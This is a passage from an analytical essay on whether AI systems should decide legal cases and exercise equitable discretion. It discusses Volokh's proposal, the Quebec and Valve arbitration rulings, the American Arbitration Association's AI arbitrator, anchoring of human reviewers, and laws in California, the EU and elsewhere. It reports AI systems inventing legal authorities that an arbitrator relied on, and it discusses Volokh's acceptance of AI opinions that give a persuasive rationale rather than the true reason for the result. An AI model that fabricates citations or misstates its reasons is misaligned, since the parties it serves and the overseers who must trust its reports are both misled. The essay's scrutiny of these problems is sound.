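Volokh would first have the program only draft opinions for judges. He compares the next step to promotion in a law firm, where partners check a junior lawyer's drafts until they trust her enough to make her a partner. If judges almost never had to revise the program's drafts, he would let it decide cases alone, partly because a judge who reviews the drafts can reintroduce her own prejudices. His examples include favouring a friend's client or litigants with "sympathetic, though legally irrelevant, life stories". An equitable judge has to distinguish such stories from circumstances that the legislature failed to foresee,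 so removing the judge is an improvement only if the program can do that too.

A contest over ten cases might not show whether a program can exercise discretion. If one wage claim in a hundred calls for an exception, a random set of ten has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, so a program that never makes exceptions could pass. The organisers would have to deliberately include claims that call for an exception.

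Persuasion may also be too easy to achieve. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, the better advocate often won on questions that had divided real courts, and a program that looks for the most persuasive opinion is a kind of advocate. Volokh trusts the panel to resist manipulation, since it could consist of retired judges with decades of practice in doing so. Testers could check this by showing half the panel the program's best opinion for the cook and the other half its best opinion for the restaurant. If most of each half agreed with what they read, the panel would be judging the writing more than the result.

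Volokh quotes his fellow law professors Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, who say it is an open question whether anyone can program software to make equitable corrections to an unjust rule. He answers that software that fails in such cases is not ready, and may never be. His argument therefore depends on software that succeeds in these cases, but some objections would apply even to that software.

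### Someone to answer for the decision

The losing party can blame the law when it dictates the result, but when the law leaves a choice, they can reasonably expect whoever made that choice to answer for it. This means giving the real reason and facing some consequence if the reason was bad. Appeal courts, disciplinary bodies and sometimes voters can hold a judge to this. A program has no career to lose and cannot be ashamed of a bad reason. If discretion belongs only to those who can answer for its use, a program should not have it, however good its decisions are.

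Volokh values a judge's oath and sense of personal responsibility as means to fair and sound results, so he thinks a court could do without them if it got those results another way. He also thinks human judges are less accountable than people suppose. They often decide motions in a single line, and most decline to discuss their cases afterwards. A program could write a full opinion every time, and testers could change a party's race and rerun the case to see whether the result changes, which nobody can do reliably with a human judge.

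But Volokh accepts that the opinion might not explain the decision. He wants the program to choose the result it can defend most persuasively and print that defence, "not to write a true account of why the result was reached". He thinks judges do much the same, because people often cannot tell why they reached a discretionary judgment. This is a bigger concession in equity than in routine cases. If the opinion excuses the cook because the registry was closed, later claimants will rely on that reason, and it will mislead them if the program's decision actually depended on something else.

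People can still answer for the program as a whole, much as an airline's managers answer for its autopilot. A minister who approved it can publish its error rate and resign if it is too high. The minister could tell the cook how often the program goes wrong, but not why it ruled against her. A cook who mainly wants her wages may not mind this if she can appeal, but one who thinks the court chose unfairly between her and the restaurant would have nobody to argue with.

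### A hearing by whoever decides

A recent Quebec case on a related principle arose from a dispute between an association of residential-care providers and Santé Québec, the provincial health agency, under an agreement that required notice of claims within 90 days. The arbitrator relied on legal authorities that did not exist, which an AI system had apparently invented.

The losing side challenged the award on two grounds, according to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*. It argued that the 90-day limit unlawfully shortened the time for bringing claims. The Superior Court disagreed, holding that an arbitrator's error of law is no reason to annul an award and that the limit was valid in any case. The losing side also argued that the arbitrator had let AI make part of his decision. The court annulled the award on this ground in April 2026. It found that he had "delegated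 part of his decision-making power", according to *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026).

Sookman (2026), in *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision*, traces the ruling to the maxim that "he who decides must hear". Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide, and a party has been heard only if the person who decides heard them. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* points out that the court asked whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties chose, and did not prohibit arbitrators from using AI. Volokh would judge the result and ignore the process. The Quebec court did nearly the opposite, since it upheld the deadline but still annulled the award.

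The objection to automated judges also depends on the premise that only someone who can understand a party's situation can hear her. Volokh illustrates this with a 1968 Russian song honouring lawyers who defended critics of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The singer reproaches the judges for failing to understand people like themselves. Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, whom Volokh also quotes, argue that a machine could not even follow a rule in the full sense, because it has had no childhood and shares none of the social practices in which people learn what rules are for.

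Volokh replies that parties need compassionate judgments more than compassionate judges, and that his panel could mark opinions for compassion as well as legal skill. This is a good answer if a hearing is meant only to reach the right result. If it is also meant to show respect, a machine might decide correctly and still not give the cook the respect she was owed. Volokh concedes that if the public will accept only human judges, even irrationally, that may be reason enough to keep them. He thinks opinions may change, as they did on in vitro fertilisation, which 26 per cent of respondents approved of in a 1969 American poll and 60 per cent in 1978. However, litigants can rarely tell whether a judgment was right in the way couples could tell whether fertility treatment had worked.

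The Quebec maxim alone would not exclude a machine that both parties had chosen, because the machine would go through all the evidence in the file before deciding. The maxim is more likely to exclude a human judge who signs a machine's draft after skimming the file.

### Authority to make law

If Hart is right, a judge who fills a gap in the law makes new law, which binds people who never agreed to it. In a democracy, lawmakers are normally elected or appointed by people who were. Nobody has elected a language model or confirmed its appointment, and its developer is usually a private company. On this argument, a model's ruling on whether the daughter inherits the dead cook's claim would not be binding, even if it were wise. Making an exception to a statute requires at least as much authority as filling a gap, because the judge is setting aside words that the legislature enacted.

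A legislature could give AI judges the authority they lack. Volokh believes that putting them on the American federal courts would require a constitutional amendment, and that such a large change should have very broad support. Politicians could then choose among programs with different legal philosophies, as they now choose among people. Senators could ask a program how it would decide controversial cases. Human nominees avoid such questions because an answer might commit them in advance, since they could lose face by ruling differently later. A program presumably would not have this concern.

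This answers the claim that a machine could never hold such authority, though it is less clear what the senators would have appointed. A judge who changes her mind is still the person they confirmed, but if a developer retrains a model, the new version may decide cases differently, and the senators would never have examined it. They could insist on keeping the old version, but it could not learn about new kinds of fraud.

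Arbitrators need less authority than judges do, because their awards bind only the parties and generally set no precedent. Volokh therefore suggests trying automated judges in arbitration first. A consumer group and a business group could agree on a set of test cases and acceptable results, and endorse any program that produced those results.

### Codified and equitable justice

Legislators could avoid some of these problems by leaving less to discretion. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, contrast equitable justice, which depends on discretionary moral judgment, with codified justice, which favours standardisation. They predict that AI will strengthen codified justice. Machines are efficient and at least look impartial, so as people got used to them they would value standardisation more, which would lead to more use of machines. Re and Solow-Niederman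 expect the greatest impact in areas such as criminal justice and appeals, where people often consider discretion paramount.

If they are right, nobody may need to prove that a machine can exercise equitable discretion. A legislature could replace "within a reasonable time" with "within thirty days" so that software could apply the rule, and voters might be content with the result.

Events since 2019 support the prediction only in part. American sentencing had been heavily codified, but it became less so in 2025, when the Sentencing Commission abolished its formal departures and left judges to weigh all the statutory factors. Language models can also read a vague standard in ordinary English, which removes one reason for rewriting the law. It was easier to assume in 2019 that a machine would need precise rules.

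Codification can also happen without any change to a statute. GPT-5 applied South Dakota's flexible standard the same way in all 100 runs of the car accident experiment. If every court in the state used a model like that, the standard would in effect become a rule, though the legislature had never voted for one. Arbitration bodies have begun to select disputes that suit the software. This selection is a milder form of what Re and Solow-Niederman expected, because the law doesn't change and a person still decides unusual cases.

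### Where the discretion goes

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) argue that a court cannot eliminate discretion by handing a question to a machine. They propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which a value judgment removed from one stage of a decision reappears at another. A judge who asks a model whether the constitution protects a certain right no longer weighs the arguments herself, but she still uses judgment in choosing the model and wording the question.

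To illustrate this, Coan and Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus questions from two recent US Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on affirmative action in university admissions. The two models agreed closely with each other, but their answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Both also reversed their answers every time they received standard counterarguments that any first-year law student could have produced. These models are now several generations old, and some later models gave way far less often in Suttle and Lillis's trials. But even with a perfectly consistent model, somebody would still have to choose the wording of the prompt.

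In an automated wages court, an official might make several such choices before the cook had even lost her job:

- **The model.** Rizner's models gave nearly opposite advice about breaking a contract.
- **The instructions.** Telling the model to follow the law instead of doing justice could be enough to defeat the cook's claim, as Katz and Zamir's results suggest.
- **The threshold for referral.** A cautious setting would send the daughter's claim to a judge, while a less cautious one might decide it as if the law were clear.

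Discretion is spread over many judges, each of whom sees the parties, whereas the official's choices would affect every claimant at once and she would meet none of them. A prompt is also a general instruction written in advance, so it has the defect Aristotle found in statutes. A catch-all instruction to respect the deadline's purpose would leave the model to judge what that purpose requires. The official and the model would then share the discretion, and neither the restaurant nor the cook could easily tell how much each had.

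Coan and Surden still see promise in language models for courts, especially for modest uses such as research and editing, and in busy lower courts with fairly simple questions. They also admit that their comparison with physics is rough. Even if the comparison holds, relocating discretion matters, because a choice that one official makes in private is harder to challenge than a thousand judgments in open court. A court could reduce this problem by treating its prompts like procedural rules, publishing drafts for comment and announcing every change.

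### A person who signs the draft

Most institutions that use AI for decisions keep a person at the end of the process. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, which administers private disputes, launched what it calls an AI arbitrator. According to the Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the tool handles construction disputes between two parties who rely only on documents, and both must opt in. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the Association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

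Once the parties confirm that the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator has summarised their submissions correctly, it analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues it. The Association says the human arbitrator remains accountable for the award, but the tool still counts as an automated judge because it drafts the whole decision. The Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* answers "Not yet" to the question of whether the tool suits complex or subjective cases. The Association has kept it away from the disputes in which equitable discretion would matter most.

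The human arbitrator may find it hard to think independently about a case after seeing a finished draft decision. Psychologists call this anchoring, the pull of a starting value on a later judgment even when that value deserves no weight. In an experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues, German lawyers rolled loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of nine chose about eight months on average, and those who rolled three chose about five. A reasoned draft deserves much more weight than a dice roll, so its pull is harder to resist and notice.

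Equitable exceptions are especially vulnerable to anchoring. An arbitrator who checks a draft can see whether a date or a citation is wrong. But if the draft correctly states that the cook filed on day thirty-one and that the limit is thirty days, she sees no error and has to think of the missing exception herself. The Quebec arbitrator signed off on authorities that a search would have shown did not exist, and a reviewer who misses that kind of error is unlikely to notice that an argument has been left out.

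Outsiders may not be able to tell how much the person contributed. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone would detect excessive reliance on AI if no invented citations revealed it. Parties to the Association's cases never see the program's draft, so they cannot compare it with the award. Publishing how often arbitrators change the result would help, but a low figure could mean either that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators have stopped checking. Volokh's promotion rule has the same problem where it relies on judges almost never revising the drafts. His blind contest is better evidence because its experts do not start from a draft they are expected to approve.

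A court could measure anchoring with closed cases. It would give one group of reviewers a draft that dismisses the cook's claim, and a similar group an equally careful draft that allows it. If a share *a* approve the dismissal and a share *b* approve the exception, the share who would have signed either is at least

a + b − 1.

If 90 per cent of reviewers approve the dismissal and 80 per cent approve the exception, at least 70 per cent would have approved whichever draft they received. The law may allow both results in some of those cases, but then the program has exercised the discretion and the reviewer has only endorsed the result.

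The obvious remedy is for the reviewer to read the file and write down a provisional decision before opening the draft. This would use up much of the time that the software saves. The Association reports that early tests were 20 to 25 per cent faster and at least 35 per cent cheaper, but does not say how much of the savings comes from arbitrators thinking less. A court could reserve the slower method for cases with some sign of an equitable problem, such as a claimant who missed a deadline and gave a reason.

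### What the law allowed in late 2026

American courts have not yet decided whether an arbitrator may leave his decision to AI. John LaPaglia, who had lost an arbitration against the games company Valve, asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, arguing that the arbitrator had outsourced his role. His evidence, according to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, was that the arbitrator had issued a long award over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the final briefs, and had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip. LaPaglia also said the award contained claims that nobody had put in evidence, including that the children's game Roblox had succeeded with horror elements.

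LaPaglia compared the AI to an impostor. Courts have cancelled awards when an unqualified person sat on a panel, because nobody can tell how that person influenced the result. The rest of his case was weaker. His lawyer's clerk had asked ChatGPT whether AI wrote the paragraph about Roblox, and offered its answer as evidence. Valve replied that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer for AI-fabricated citations, and that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it. The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 without deciding the question about AI, because the dispute involved less than the $75,000 needed for federal jurisdiction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourced His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) describes the case.

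According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the Quebec ruling four months later appears to be the first in which a state court set aside an AI-drafted award. California's governor then signed a statute on 30 September 2026 that bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), also prohibits arbitrators from relying on AI-generated information outside the record unless they first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment.

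This could affect the Association's tool. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys arbitrators* (2026) concluded that an earlier version of the bill would have kept the tool out of arbitrations based in California. The final text does not define what counts as a part of decision-making. An arbitrator who lets a program apply the law and draft the award has arguably delegated part of the decision, though the Association would reply that the person still decides. The statute also covers only AI that can generate content such as text or images, so it might not cover a program that only told the arbitrator there was an 80 per cent chance of liability, even if she followed the figure every time.

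The ban may not survive a challenge either. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) quotes law professor David Horton, who thinks a categorical state ban could conflict with federal arbitration law. Another professor, Amy Schmitz, points out that the 1925 federal statute requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which might include an agreement to use AI. But she doubts a court would enforce an award that no human had signed.

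California's rules on using generative AI are less strict for judges than for arbitrators. A California Assembly analysis of the bill describes an existing standard for what judges "should" do when they use generative AI in deciding cases, such as keeping confidential information out of the system. The new statute only requires the state's Judicial Council to revisit that standard.

The European Union's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it helps a court to interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, and includes similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. Such systems must allow human oversight, and their overseers must be able to stay aware that they may be tempted to rely too much on the output. The Act's preamble states that final decisions must remain a "human-driven activity", but the preamble is not binding in the way the articles are, and the Act does not list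 automated judging as a prohibited practice. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date for systems used in courts is 2 December 2027.

Brazil and China use AI in their courts on a larger scale and also leave the decision to people. A 2025 resolution of Brazil's National Council of Justice lets judges use generative AI as an aid but keeps them fully responsible for their rulings. China's Supreme People's Court stated in 2022 that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. A court in Shenzhen has since introduced a language model that helps its judges draft judgments. These rules establish who is responsible for a ruling, but they don't ensure that judges have time to think about it. The average Brazilian judge has less than an hour for each final ruling and will find it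 hard to give a plausible draft more than a quick reading.

### Consent with an appeal to a person

The parties could agree to let a machine decide, provided the loser could appeal to a human judge. Their consent would authorize the machine to decide, and the appeal would give the loser a hearing and make a person accountable for the result. Re and Solow-Niederman discuss a broader division of labour between human and AI adjudicators, and warn that it would create its own difficulties.

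Consent means most when it is easy to refuse. Two building companies can turn down the Association's AI arbitrator and use ordinary arbitration instead. The cook might find the same clause in the employment contract she signed on her first day, when refusing would have meant losing the job. Bloomberg Government reports that the Association expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment disputes, and that workers' lawyers already consider employment arbitration biased towards employers. It would be fairer to ask the cook after the dispute had arisen, and to offer her a human hearing at the same price.

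Arbitration law currently allows far less than a full appeal. Horton explains that American courts may overturn an award only for reasons such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and generally may not examine the arbitrator's reasoning. He doubts that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award. If a machine wrongly refused the cook an exception, she would probably have no remedy in court unless a statute or the arbitration body's own rules allowed an appeal on the merits. A judge would also need to decide that appeal afresh, reading the file before the machine's opinion.

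Even a generous right of appeal helps only those who use it. Suppose a program wrongly dismisses the flood claims of 200 workers, one in ten appeals, and the judges correct every case they see. The other 180 workers will still lose their wages. People who have gone three months without pay are among the least likely to litigate again.

A court with an automated judge could do more than an ordinary court for workers who never appealed. Once an appeal judge had ruled that the time limit stops running while the registry is closed, the court could give the program that ruling, run every flood claim again, and reopen those that came out differently. Courts do not normally reopen final judgments, so the legislature would have to authorise this before the first claim was filed, and employers would have to accept that a case they had won might be reopened.
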